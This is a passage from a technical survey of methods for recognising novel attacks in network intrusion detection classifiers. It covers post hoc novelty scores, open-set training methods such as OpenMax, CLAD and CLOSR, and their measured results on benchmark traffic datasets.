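FTP password guessing (attempts to break into a file-transfer service) was either entirely recognisable as unfamiliar or not at all, depending on which other attacks were in the training data. This may be because training on a similar attack, here password guessing against SSH remote logins, makes the network keep the relevant features, so the new attack falls between classes, where the network is less confident. The half-recognised SSH guessing in the first column fits this explanation only loosely, and three training mixtures are too few to settle it. The network confidently assigned botnet traffic to a known class both times it was absent from the training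 data.

For network traffic, the ranking is most likely to hold when the novel attack differs from benign traffic and from every known attack in features the classifier already needed. Being far from all the training data does not guarantee that the ranking holds. In Vaze and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on photographs was worse at detecting random noise (AUROC 0.79) than photographs of new kinds of object (0.83).

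Classifiers may also have more room to improve than the usual 99% accuracy suggests. On the strict split by attack campaign that Campos used, balanced accuracy at naming attack types was only 38%. If better features or training raised that figure, recognition of novel attacks might rise with it, as it did for images. Checking this would require measuring both on the same strict split.

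## Adding a novelty score to a trained classifier

A designer can add a novelty score to a trained classifier without retraining it, by calculating the score for each flow from the classifier's logits, embeddings or both. If the score is above the rejection threshold, the detector labels the flow "unknown", and otherwise it gives the class the classifier predicted. Researchers call these scores post hoc because they are calculated after training. Most originated in image recognition, where papers often define them as measures of familiarity. In the formulas below, a higher score always means a less familiar flow.

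### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the largest softmax probability:

score = 1 − max p(k)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the maximum softmax probability the standard baseline. This score needs no extra data and almost no computing time. Its weakness is softmax's overconfidence, and the 2016 paper already warned that the probability on its own is a misleading measure of confidence.

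A variant uses the entropy of all the probabilities, which is low when one class dominates. *NetMamba+* (2026), a traffic classifier, applies temperature scaling to the logits before computing the entropy. It reached AUROCs of up to 0.98 on unknown applications, attacks and malware. All the known traffic came from one dataset and the unknown traffic from others, so the score may partly have detected a change of network. The result also depended on finding a suitable temperature.

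Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the logits directly:

energy = −T × log[exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + … + exp(z(K)/T)]

T is again a temperature, and setting it to 1 leaves nothing to tune. The known flow in the earlier example has logits 9, 2 and 1, so the sum in the brackets is 8,103.1 + 7.4 + 2.7 = 8,113.2, and the energy is −9.001. The novel flow has logits 1, −6 and −7, so the sum is 2.72 and the energy is −1.001.

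| Flow | Logits | 1 − largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known denial-of-service flow | 9, 2, 1 | 0.0012 | −9.001 |
| Novel attack | 1, −6, −7 | 0.0012 | −1.001 |

Any energy threshold between −9 and −1 separates the two flows. Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Here, adding the largest logit cancels the difference in energy between the flows, so the softmax probability cannot separate them.

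The softmax and energy scores were both tested on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs, with six other image collections as unknowns. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, 51% of the unknown images passed as known under softmax and 33% under energy. The average AUROC was only slightly higher for energy, at 0.919 compared with 0.909, and softmax had the better AUROC on two of the six collections.

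Negated energy is close to the largest logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommend. The two differ when several classes have high logits. For example, logits of 5, 5, 5 give an energy of −6.1 and logits of 5, 0, 0 give −5.0, so a flow that matches three known attacks equally well counts as more familiar than one that resembles a single attack. This is reasonable for a novelty score, since uncertainty between known classes is not evidence of a new one.

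Liu and colleagues also describe energy as aligned with the probability density of the inputs, meaning that common kinds of input get low energy and rare ones high energy. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training data by raising the correct logit and lowering the others. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so it does not fix their overall level, which energy measures, and it has no term that raises the energy of flows outside the training data. Far from that data, the largest logit of a ReLU network can keep growing, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem, and the most extreme flow would then have the lowest energy.

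### Scores from a disturbed network or input

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Normally all the units are on again once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps many plausible models in play rather than a single best one. Leaving dropout on and running the same flow through the network R times therefore gives R plausible answers, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty:

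score = √{[(p₁ − m)² + … + (p_R − m)²] / R}

p₁ to p_R are the probabilities of the predicted class in each run, and m is their average. Runs that give 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 have a spread of 0.008, while runs that give 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40 have a spread of 0.23. Computing the score takes R passes through the network instead of one. The score fails when a novel flow lies so deep inside a known class's region that every run makes the same confident prediction.

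Zhao and colleagues disturb the weights instead. They make several copies of the network, add random noise to each, and measure how far the copies' average answer lies from the original answer:

change = ‖g(average probabilities of the copies) − g(original probabilities)‖, where g(p) = log p − log(1 − p)

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. A small change marks the flow as unknown, which reverses the rule for dropout. The two rules need not conflict, because dropout measures how much the runs differ from one another, while this method measures how far their average moves. Zhao and colleagues reason that noise shifts the answers for known flows predictably, while the shifts for unknown flows fluctuate around zero. On two of their three industrial datasets, though, the best noise was two and four times as large as the spread of the weights. Copies that noisy retain little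 of what the network learned, so the method may mostly measure how extreme the original probabilities were, which would make it similar to the softmax score.

The noise signal alone was weak on two of the datasets, so Zhao and colleagues use it only to pick out the clearest unknown flows. A second classifier learns to separate these from the known training flows and searches the remaining traffic for more. A decision tree then repeats the step with the enlarged set. On the gas-pipeline data, the procedure raised accuracy across known and unknown classes from 73% to 95%. It recognised 89% of unknown flows, against 82% for the best competing method. On another dataset, accuracy rose from 72% to 99.96%.

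These results come from more favourable conditions than most operators face. The extra classifiers train on unlabelled traffic that already contains the unknown attacks, so they learn little from a single flow of a new attack. Zhao and colleagues also chose the amount of noise and the threshold using validation data that included a fifth of the unknown-class flows. The chosen thresholds ranged from 4.5 to 13, so a value chosen on one plant's data might be useless at another.

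ODIN, which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks (2017)* introduced, disturbs the input. It softens the probabilities with a temperature T and then nudges every feature of the flow x by a small step ε in whichever direction raises the largest probability:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of log max p(k))

score = 1 − max p(k), computed on x′ with temperature T

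The gradient measures how the probability responds to a change in each feature, and its sign gives the direction. The nudge usually raises the probability more for known inputs than for unknown ones, which widens the gap between them. The temperature alone would not separate the two example flows, because dividing the logits by 20 gives both a largest probability of 42%.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the network. It also needs good values for T and ε, which the 2017 paper chose using out-of-distribution images. In *SAFE-NID*, Matejek, Gehani and colleagues (2025) tried ODIN on network packets with a software library's default values, since a defender has no examples of future attacks to tune on. In some tests, more than 20% of the known packets received identical scores, which made it impossible to set a sensible threshold. One network had an AUROC of 0.92 on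 a withheld attack but caught none of it when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms.

### Scores from the position of the embedding

The remaining scores compare a flow's embedding, h, with the embeddings of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They compute the mean μ(c) of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how widely the points scatter in each direction. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

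score = min over classes c of (h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training data vary less. Suppose each embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A flow that differs from the mean by 3 in only the first number scores (3/2)² = 2.25, while one that differs by 3 in only the second scores (3/0.5)² = 36.

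Lee and colleagues trained a network on ten kinds of object and tested it on photographs of house numbers. When the threshold accepted 95% of known images, the softmax score rejected 32% of the unknown ones, ODIN 87% and the plain Mahalanobis distance 55%. Adding a small ODIN-like change to the input raised the Mahalanobis figure to 92%, and also combining distances from several layers raised it to 96%, so much of the method's advantage came from these two additions.

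The weak point is the assumption that one shared bell shape fits every class. Benign traffic is so varied that it more likely forms several separate clusters, and their mean can lie in an empty region where a novel attack would look typical. Results on images have also varied widely between networks. *Mahalanobis++ (2025)* corrects much of this variation by first dividing each embedding by its length. This discards the embedding's size, which Vaze and colleagues found informative, but it consistently improved the Mahalanobis score in tests on 44 image networks. Another variant, one of several described in *MM++ (2026)*, subtracts the distance to a single background distribution for all the training data.

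Even the improved versions miss most unknowns when the new classes are hard to distinguish. *Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026)* compared 21 post-hoc scores on unknown classes of photographs. When 95% of known images were accepted, the best score for the strongest network also accepted 64% of unknown images, and the best score for the weakest network accepted 80%. Mahalanobis-family scores were best for six of the eight networks, but only marginally better than the runner-up.

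*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors (2022)* avoids any assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the training embeddings, each divided by its length, and measures how far the new one is from its k-th closest neighbour:

score = ‖h − h(k)‖

where h(k) is the k-th nearest training embedding. Using the 25th neighbour, say, instead of the first keeps a few stray or mislabelled training flows from making a region look familiar. The price is memory for all the stored embeddings and time to search them. A small group of training flows can also cause trouble: if a class has only 11 examples, the 25th neighbour of its members belongs to another class or does not exist.

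The last score is the likelihood of the embedding under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training embeddings. Matejek and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that has nothing to do with network flows. It converts embeddings step by step into points u that follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. Each step splits the embedding into halves a and b, leaves b alone, and changes a by amounts that a small network computes from b:

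a′ = a × exp(s(b)) + t(b)

Since b is still available, the step can run in reverse, and shuffling the numbers between steps lets every one of them influence the others. The reversibility gives an exact formula for the density:

log density(h) = log bell-curve density(u) + sum of all the s values

score = −log density(h)

The sum of the s values corrects for how much the transformation stretches space. This model can represent curved or divided clusters that the Mahalanobis distance fails to capture, but it has to be trained and can overfit. Liu and colleagues note that densities from generative models had proved unreliable for spotting unfamiliar inputs. Modelling embeddings instead of raw inputs may avoid part of that problem.

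### Six detectors on the same network traffic

In an early comparison of such scores on network flows, Corsini and Yang ran six detectors on the three CIC-IDS2018 training mixtures they had used for the softmax score, again setting each threshold to reject 5% of known traffic. The detectors were the softmax score, dropout spread, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance with an ODIN-like nudge, distance to the 25th nearest neighbour within the predicted class, and a silhouette score, which compares a flow's distances to the class centres. The table gives the percentage of all unseen attack flows that each detector rejected after ordinary training.

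| Detector | Trained on FTP password guessing and two floods | Trained on SSH password guessing and two floods | Trained on botnet traffic and two floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 33.9 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| Dropout spread | 48.1 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| ODIN | 20.6 | 51.4 | 58.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.7 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 83.9 | 59.5 | 64.8 |
| Silhouette | 9.5 | 25.4 | 17.9 |

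Corsini and Yang judged nearest-neighbour distance the best detector overall, but in the table it comes first only in the first column. Its totals ranged from 57% to 84% once they included a second version of each network, trained to pull the embeddings of each class together. The totals count flows, most of which come from a few floods. In the second mixture, one flooding tool accounts for half of all the unseen flows, and nearest-neighbour distance caught 20% of its flows while the softmax score caught 76%. If every attack type is given equal weight, nearest-neighbour distance averages 75%, 82% and 74% over the three mixtures, and the softmax score averages 28%, 45% and 39%.

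The difference is clearest for botnet traffic. In the two mixtures that left it out of training, nearest-neighbour distance caught 97% and 99% of it, while the softmax score caught none. The botnet flows probably fell in a region where the classifier is confident but there are few training flows. In the first mixture, however, nearest-neighbour distance caught only 1% of the flows from one HTTP denial-of-service tool, and the Mahalanobis distance caught all of them.

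ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector did worse in intrusion detection than in image recognition, even though Corsini and Yang had used extra attacks to tune both. They suspect the problem is the small change that both methods make to each input before scoring it. The change is the same size for every feature, which suits pixels because they all share one scale, but a flow mixes packet counts, durations and yes-or-no features.

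The experiment has several limitations. Corsini and Yang used embeddings of only two numbers so that they could plot them, and distances may behave differently in the larger embeddings of a typical network. They left infiltration attacks out of the evaluation because neither the classifier nor the detectors handled them well, which makes the totals somewhat optimistic. They also report a single figure for each combination, and repeated training can change such figures drastically. When Zaro trained the same neural network five times from different random starts, it caught 88% of an unseen botnet family in one run and none of it in the other four.

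### Combining detectors

Since different detectors catch different attacks, Corsini and Yang tried a union of twelve, the six detectors on each of the two versions of the network, which rejects a flow if any member does. Across the three mixtures it rejected between 93% and 99% of unseen attack flows, but also up to 36% of benign validation traffic. If twelve detectors each flagged 5% of benign flows independently, the union would flag 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The lower figure of 36% means that the detectors partly agreed on which benign flows looked odd.

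A union of three scores (softmax, nearest-neighbour distance and ODIN) still rejected 92% to 97% of the unseen attacks and halved the false positives, but that leaves far too many for most networks. The totals also overstate how well both unions work because they include attacks from CIC-IDS2017, a dataset from another network. The detectors also rejected over 70% of that network's benign traffic, so they were largely reacting to the change of network.

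Averaging is an alternative to a union. *CITADEL (2026)*, a detector of radio jamming in industrial wireless networks, averages three scores: energy, Mahalanobis distance and a measure of the difference between two distributions. This produces a single combined score, whose false-positive rate does not grow with each score added. The drawback is that two normal scores can mask one that justifies an alarm, so *CITADEL* also flags any input for which the measure of difference between distributions is extreme.

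### A safeguard for individual packets

Matejek and colleagues built their detector, SAFE-NID, to classify packets because a flow's statistics are complete only when the flow ends. In CIC-IDS2017, a packet arrives an average of 31 seconds before the end of its flow. They converted that dataset and UNSW-NB15 into about 82 million labelled packets. Each input contains the first 1,500 bytes of the payload and a few header fields. They left out the network addresses, which would have identified the attacking machines. They trained three types of neural network to label packets benign or malicious, and all were more than 99% accurate on the attacks in their training data.

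To imitate new attacks, they withheld one attack category at a time from CIC-IDS2017 and retrained the classifier. Their summary, that such classifiers correctly label only 1% of novel attacks, describes the worst cases. Detection of password guessing fell from 99.9% to 0.3% against FTP and from nearly 100% to 0.3% against SSH, and detection of infiltration fell from 99.5% to 7.8%. But the classifier still caught 94% of password guessing against web pages and 75% of one flooding tool's packets, probably because related attacks remained in the training data. Detection fell below 1% for three of the fourteen withheld categories, including Heartbleed, whose detection rate was only 44% even when the classifier had trained on it.

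The safeguard consists of two normalizing flows, one for benign and one for malicious packets. Each has 20 steps and learns the distribution of the classifier's internal values. When a packet arrives, the classifier labels it, and the flow for that label computes how unlikely the packet's internal values are. Matejek and colleagues tested the safeguard on the three categories that had both a large fall in detection and plenty of packets. The table gives the AUROC for separating each category from all other test traffic, using their most accurate combination, which had a transformer as the classifier.

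| Withheld attack | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 0.403 | 0.413 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Infiltration | 0.317 | 0.304 | 0.955 | 0.967 |
| SSH password guessing | 0.192 | 0.183 | 0.982 | 0.990 |

The softmax and energy scores did worse than guessing, because they made the withheld attacks look more familiar than ordinary traffic. Energy removes one defect of softmax, but it still depends on the logits, and the transformer gave these attacks large ones. The Mahalanobis distance did almost as well as the normalizing flow, so most of the gain came from using the network's internal representations and little from the flow's extra complexity.

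At a threshold that rejected 5% of known traffic, the normalizing flow caught all the password guessing and 78% of infiltration. But there were between 646 and 1,954 known packets for every withheld one, so a 5% false-positive rate means about 32 false flags for every SSH guessing packet caught, 81 for FTP guessing and 125 for infiltration. Matejek and colleagues acknowledge that some networks could not tolerate losing 5% of their normal traffic.

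For each attack, the table reports the result from whichever of three internal layers worked best, and a defender could not choose the layer so well. For SSH password guessing, the normalizing flow caught every packet when it used the first of these layers but only 45% when it used the last, just before the output. Matejek and colleagues attribute such drops to feature collapse, in which the later layers of a classifier map different inputs to nearly the same values. They recommend using the intermediate layers for future datasets, which is a useful rule, but they derived it from the same few attacks.

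The safeguard adds 23 to 60 microseconds per packet. That is at most 2.5% more time for the transformer, which takes 2,418 microseconds, and about 16% to 41% more for the simplest of the three networks, which takes 145 microseconds.

Matejek and colleagues do not consider an attacker who knows about the safeguard and shapes packets to evade it. Their results therefore apply to attacks that happen to be new. An adversary who can probe the detector may find packets that it scores as typical, and Matejek and colleagues note that methods that learn the distribution of the training data are known to be vulnerable to this. For a plant that expects a patient, well-resourced intruder, this omission matters more than a difference of a few hundredths in AUROC.

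### When labels, memory or time are short

Every score here works better when the training data are labelled by attack type. When Corsini and Yang merged the attacks into one class, nearest-neighbour distance lost between 9 and 12 percentage points in each mixture, and the softmax score fell from 34% to 9% in the first mixture. If only binary labels are available, nearest-neighbour distance is still a sound choice, since it needs no class means. The Mahalanobis distance makes it possible to add a new attack as a class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues do this by computing the mean of the new class's examples and updating the covariance, so an analyst who has labelled a handful of flows can name the attack the same day. ODIN is hard to justify without examples of novel attacks to tune it on.

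Nearest-neighbour search has to keep every training embedding in memory, which takes about 2.6 gigabytes for ten million flows with embeddings of 64 four-byte numbers. The Mahalanobis distance for ten classes needs only ten means and one matrix, or about 19 kilobytes, which would fit on a small device beside a plant's controllers. Storing a random sample of the embeddings saves memory, but the sample may leave out rare kinds of benign traffic, such as a yearly maintenance routine, which the detector would then flag as novel.

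Energy and the softmax score add almost no running time, and energy also works with XGBoost, which produces logits but no embeddings. Dropout adds the most time to a slow classifier because it multiplies the whole running time. Matejek and colleagues suggest using the transformer and its safeguard to protect a mail server or a store of personal data, and the simplest network with a softmax score for less sensitive traffic that has to move fast. In their tests, though, the simplest network with softmax caught 0.1% of FTP password guessing, 1.5% of SSH password guessing and 12% of infiltration at a 5% rejection rate. Replacing softmax with a normalizing flow raised these figures to 7%, 31% and 30%, so a fast classifier with weak embeddings limits what any added score can achieve.

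## Training a classifier to recognise unknown classes

Adding a score to a trained classifier cannot recover features that ordinary training has discarded. Several families of methods therefore change the loss, the final calculation or the training data so that the classifier can place a flow outside every known class.

### One yes-or-no output per class

Softmax always shares out 100% among the known classes. Deep Open Classification (DOC), which Shu, Xu and Liu introduced in 2017 for sorting text documents, drops this rule. Each class gets its own output between 0 and 1, computed with the sigmoid function:

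p(k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z(k))]

For a flow of class y, the loss is

loss = −log p(y) − [sum over the other classes j of log(1 − p(j))]

DOC gives each class its own sigmoid output. Training raises the output of the correct class and lowers each of the others separately, so all the outputs can be low at once. Suppose a flow has logits of −3, −4 and −5. Softmax turns them into 67%, 24% and 9%, and the detector picks the first class. Sigmoids turn them into 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.7%, so the detector can reject all three classes. After training, as Wilkie and colleagues describe, DOC fits a bell-shaped curve to each output's values and uses the curves to judge whether a new flow belongs to any known class.

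The weakness is that each output learns to reject only the other classes in the training data. For example, if packet rate alone separates floods from the other classes, such as password guessing and benign browsing, the flood output will confidently accept any new attack with a high packet rate. In Wilkie and colleagues' comparison, DOC separated novel attacks from known traffic with an AUROC of 0.570, the lowest of the methods they tried.

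### OpenMax and an early test on intrusion data

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult published in 2016, leaves the trained network alone and replaces its softmax step with one that includes an "unknown" class. It relies on extreme-value statistics, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes as a way to normalise distances in the network's penultimate layer. For each known class, OpenMax computes the average embedding, measures how far the training examples lie from it, and fits a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to those distances. For a new flow, the curve gives a number w(k) between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the flow lies farther from the class average than nearly all the training examples. OpenMax then moves that share of the logit to the unknown class:

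new z(k) = z(k) × (1 − w(k))

z(unknown) = sum over the classes k of z(k) × w(k)

Suppose the logits are 5, 1 and 0, and the flow is so far from the average of the first class that w is 0.9 for that class, with no adjustment to the others. The logits become 0.5, 1 and 0, with 4.5 for "unknown". Softmax gives the first class a probability of 98% with the original logits, but gives "unknown" 94% with the adjusted ones. OpenMax still labels a novel attack as a known class if its embedding lies close to that class's average. It reached an AUROC of 0.720 in Wilkie and colleagues' comparison.

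Boult's research group had already applied extreme-value statistics to support vector machines (SVMs), and soon afterwards tried these SVMs on intrusion data. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (Cruz, Coleman and colleagues, 2017) used the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, the predecessor of NSL-KDD. Most researchers sorted its records into normal traffic and four broad attack classes, but Cruz and colleagues labelled each exploit separately. At that level, the test file contains many exploits that the training file lacks.

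They compared two SVMs with curved boundaries. One used Platt scaling, whose S-shaped curve assigns a probability near 100% to any record far enough on the positive side of the boundary. The other, the W-SVM, used Weibull curves that bring the probability down to zero as a record moves away from the training data, which puts a limit on open space risk. Without a rejection threshold, the Platt-scaled SVM classified 91.1% of test records correctly and the W-SVM 90.1%. With one, both reached 91.5%.

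The tie says little about novel attacks because more than 95% of the test records came from known classes. Cruz and colleagues therefore also weighted the two groups:

weighted accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on known classes + c × accuracy on unknown classes

The W-SVM performed better once c reached about 7%, and its advantage grew as c increased. This is a reasonable way to choose between detectors if an operator can estimate c. Cruz and colleagues presented the experiment as a check on the theory. They did not address how to choose the threshold, and they considered the dataset too old to predict performance on a modern network.

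### Drawing each class together

Contrastive training works on pairs of flows. In its simplest form, the Siamese network, the loss for a pair at distance D is

same class: D²

different classes: [max(0, m − D)]²

Here m is a margin beyond which pushing the pair farther apart no longer reduces the loss. Flows of the same class form a cluster, separate from those of other classes. Training on pairs also helps with rare attacks, since 11 examples of a class give 55 pairs within the class and many more with other classes.

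Researchers disagree about whether this helps detect novel attacks. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RFG-HELAD*, argue that tighter known clusters leave more distance between known and unknown attacks. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) argues that the other half of the loss, which pushes the known classes apart, spreads them over more of the embedding space, so an unknown flow is more likely to land near one of them. Both effects can occur together, and which is stronger depends on the data.

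The 2026 paper tested rejection by distance on encrypted traffic from known and unseen applications, such as Microsoft Teams. When both methods accepted the same share of known flows, the distance to the nearest class centre let through 34% of the unknown flows and the softmax score let through 61%. The energy score, which needs no special training, let through about as many as the distance score, though its AUROC was somewhat lower (0.896 compared with 0.929). The test involved no attacks, but rejecting unknown attacks by distance relies on the same geometry.

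Class centres crowd closer together as the number of classes grows. If each flow's embedding has length 1, it is a point on a sphere, and K class centres spread as evenly as possible have a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between each pair. The angle between centres is then 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 95° for twelve.

### CLAD: learning only the benign class

Wilkie and colleagues designed CLAD (Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection) to avoid this crowding. Known attacks appear in training only as a contrast to benign traffic, and the loss never asks them to form clusters of their own. The distance between two embeddings is their rescaled cosine distance:

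d = (1 − cosine) / 2

This is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 0.5 for embeddings at right angles and 1 for opposite ones. For each benign flow in a training batch, the loss is

loss = average of d² over the other benign flows + average of (1 − d)² over the attack flows

For example, if a benign flow lies at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from two other benign flows and at 0.9 and 0.5 from two attack flows, the loss is 0.025 + 0.13 = 0.155. Most of the loss comes from the attack flow at 0.5, so training will mainly push that flow away. A conventional contrastive loss would also compute a loss for each attack flow, which would pull attacks of the same type together.

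The benign embeddings should then follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. After training, CLAD averages them to find the benign centre and scores each new flow by its negative cosine similarity to that centre. An anomaly detector works in much the same way, but CLAD is also trained on the ways attacks typically depart from benign traffic.

This training changes which novelty score works best. Nearest-neighbour distance did well on ordinary networks in Corsini and Yang's tests. In CLAD's embedding, however, its AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.9996 for distance to the benign centre. Wilkie and colleagues attribute the difference to the single compact benign cluster that the loss creates.

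In a separate experiment, Wilkie and colleagues withheld two attack classes and measured how far these unseen attacks lay from the benign centre. They gave distances as 1 minus the cosine, so a right angle is 1 and opposite directions are 2. Benign flows lay at an average of 0.004 from the centre, known attacks at 1.92 and unseen attacks at 0.043. They describe the unseen attacks as lying at right angles to the centre, but 0.043 corresponds to an angle of only about 17°. The unseen attacks were still farther out than the typical benign flow, which was enough for a good ranking, but the gap is narrow, and ordinary changes in a network's benign traffic could close it. With a conventional contrastive loss, the unseen attacks lay closer to the centre than the average benign flow.

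### CLOSR: one projection per class

CLAD can detect an attack but cannot identify which attack it is. Its extension, CLOSR (Contrastive Learning for Open-Set Recognition), adds a projection for every known class, including benign traffic. Each projection is a linear layer that maps the network's shared representation onto a separate sphere, where the CLAD loss pulls flows of that class together and pushes all others to the opposite side. After training, CLOSR computes a centre μ(c) on each sphere. It then assigns a flow to the class whose centre has the highest cosine similarity to the flow's projection on that sphere.

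A known flow should be close to +1 in its own projection and −1 in the others. Wilkie and colleagues assume that a novel flow, which no projection has learned to place, lands in a more or less random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given centre, so its cosines should all be near 0. The novelty score uses this difference:

score = −[sum over the classes c of P(c) × cosine(c)²]

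P(c) is the softmax probability of class c, with the cosines as logits. The score runs from −1 (familiar) to 0 (novel). An invented example with three classes shows how the score behaves.

| Flow | Cosines in the three projections | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known attack | 0.98, −0.95, −0.97 | −0.95 |
| Novel attack in a random direction | 0.10, −0.20, 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Novel attack opposite every centre | −0.90, −0.90, −0.90 | −0.81 |

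The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Squaring the cosines removes their sign, so a flow with strongly negative cosines on all three projections looks almost as familiar as a known attack. A detector could guard against this by also checking the largest cosine, which takes almost no extra computation. It's unclear how often such flows occur, but the formula worked well in a test with two withheld classes, where its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.980 for the energy score computed from the same cosines.

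The number of projections grows with the number of classes, but this is manageable for a dozen attack types. CLOSR took 0.40 milliseconds per flow, compared with 19 milliseconds for the Siamese network, which has to search its training data for neighbours.

### The Lycos2017 test

Wilkie and colleagues tested both designs on Lycos2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. They trained on benign traffic and 11 attack types, and held out Heartbleed and SQL injection for testing. They did not use these two attacks to choose any design settings. The table compares CLAD with an ordinary network, a Siamese network and two detectors trained only on benign traffic, DAE-LR and DUAD. Both detectors are based on autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild their input. The last two columns give the share of benign flows that would raise a false alarm if the detector had to catch 95% of the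 attack's flows.

| Detector | AUROC, Heartbleed | AUROC, SQL injection | False alarms, Heartbleed | False alarms, SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.072 | 0.996 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Siamese network | 0.692 | 0.997 | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| DAE-LR | 0.9998 | 0.778 | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| DUAD | 0.987 | 0.884 | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

CLAD was the only detector that did well on both attacks. Detectors that model benign traffic caught Heartbleed easily, and those trained on other web attacks caught SQL injection easily. CLAD's advantage comes from combining the two approaches, since DAE-LR beat it on Heartbleed.

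CLOSR had an AUROC of 0.974 for separating the two unseen attacks from all known traffic. A two-stage design, an anomaly detector followed by a classifier, reached 0.801, and CROSR, an extension of OpenMax, reached 0.748. OpenMax itself and DOC scored lower still. CLOSR classified 99.5% of known flows correctly, slightly fewer than the Siamese network's 99.8%. Wilkie and colleagues suggest using CLOSR to reject unknown flows and the Siamese network to classify the rest.

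These differences are large, but they are based on very few attack flows. Wilkie and colleagues don't give the size of each class, but the smallest, with 11 flows, is almost certainly one of the two unseen ones. Both unseen classes are among the three CIC-IDS2017 classes that Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2024) left out of *Enhancing trustworthiness in ML-based network intrusion detection with uncertainty quantification* because each had only a few tens of flows. The two classes therefore probably have a few dozen flows in total.

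With 11 flows, each one contributes 9 percentage points to the detection rate or AUROC for that class. A detector with a true detection rate of only 76% would still catch all 11 about one time in twenty. The flows also come from a few staged runs of the same tools, so they resemble one another more than 11 separate attacks would. Wilkie and colleagues trained each model 20 times and found CLAD's and CLOSR's average improvements statistically significant. That test rules out lucky training runs, but it doesn't compensate for the small number of attacks. The result shows that the method can work where an ordinary network fails badly, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how often it will.

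Wilkie and colleagues also set no threshold. They used only measures that average over thresholds or fix the detection rate, and left the choice to each network's security staff. That choice matters even with the AUROC of 0.974 on Lycos2017, which means that, on average, 2.6% of known flows score higher than a novel flow. In the test half of the dataset, which has almost 900,000 flows, that is about 23,000 known flows. CLOSR's recognition rate at a false-positive rate that staff could handle has not been measured.

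### Reciprocal points

A class centre marks where a class is. A reciprocal point marks where it is not, and the classifier gives a flow the name of the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPM-Net*, applied this idea to network attacks. For an embedding h of m numbers and the reciprocal point P(k) of class k, the distance is

d(k) = ‖h − P(k)‖² / m − cosine(h, P(k))

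and the logit of class k is a constant times d(k). Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on these logits, so it moves each class away from its own reciprocal point. A second loss keeps the classes from moving outwards forever:

margin loss = max(0, ‖h − P(y)‖² / m − R(y))

The network learns a limit R(y) for each class. The known classes end up around the edge of the space, which leaves the middle empty for unknown flows. The detector rejects a flow if the largest of its distances d(k) falls below a threshold.

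Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, with the reciprocal point for floods at (−1, 0) and the one for scans at (1, 0), so training has moved floods to the right and scans to the left. A flood at (3, 0) is at distance 16/2 + 1 = 9 from the flood point and 4/2 − 1 = 1 from the scan point, so the detector calls it a flood. An unfamiliar flow near the middle, at (0.2, 0), is at distances 1.72 and −0.68. Both are below the threshold of 5, so the detector rejects it.

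The design fits Vaze and colleagues' finding that unknown images tend to have small embeddings, but it can mistake unknown flows with large embeddings for known ones. A flow at (30, 0) has a distance of 481.5 from the flood point, so the detector classifies it as a flood with high confidence, although no training flow was near it. The margin loss limits only the flows in the training data. Since a ReLU network can produce ever larger embeddings as inputs grow more extreme, a detector of this kind also needs an upper limit.

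Zhang and colleagues tested RPM-Net on CIC-IDS2017, with five known classes and four unknown ones, and on UNSW-NB15, with six known and three unknown. For validation, they used two more classes from CIC-IDS2017 and one more from UNSW-NB15. An operator would need some attacks outside the training classes to validate a detector this way. The table shows the average F1 for naming known classes and two measures for recognising unknown ones, the second of which is the average precision of the "unknown" verdict over all thresholds. The extreme value machine (EVM) fits extreme-value curves around the training examples.

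| Dataset and method | F1 on known classes | AUROC | Average precision of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, softmax score | 0.9996 | 0.707 | 0.105 |
| CIC-IDS2017, EVM | 0.608 | 0.960 | 0.297 |
| CIC-IDS2017, RPM-Net | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.652 |
| UNSW-NB15, softmax score | 0.547 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
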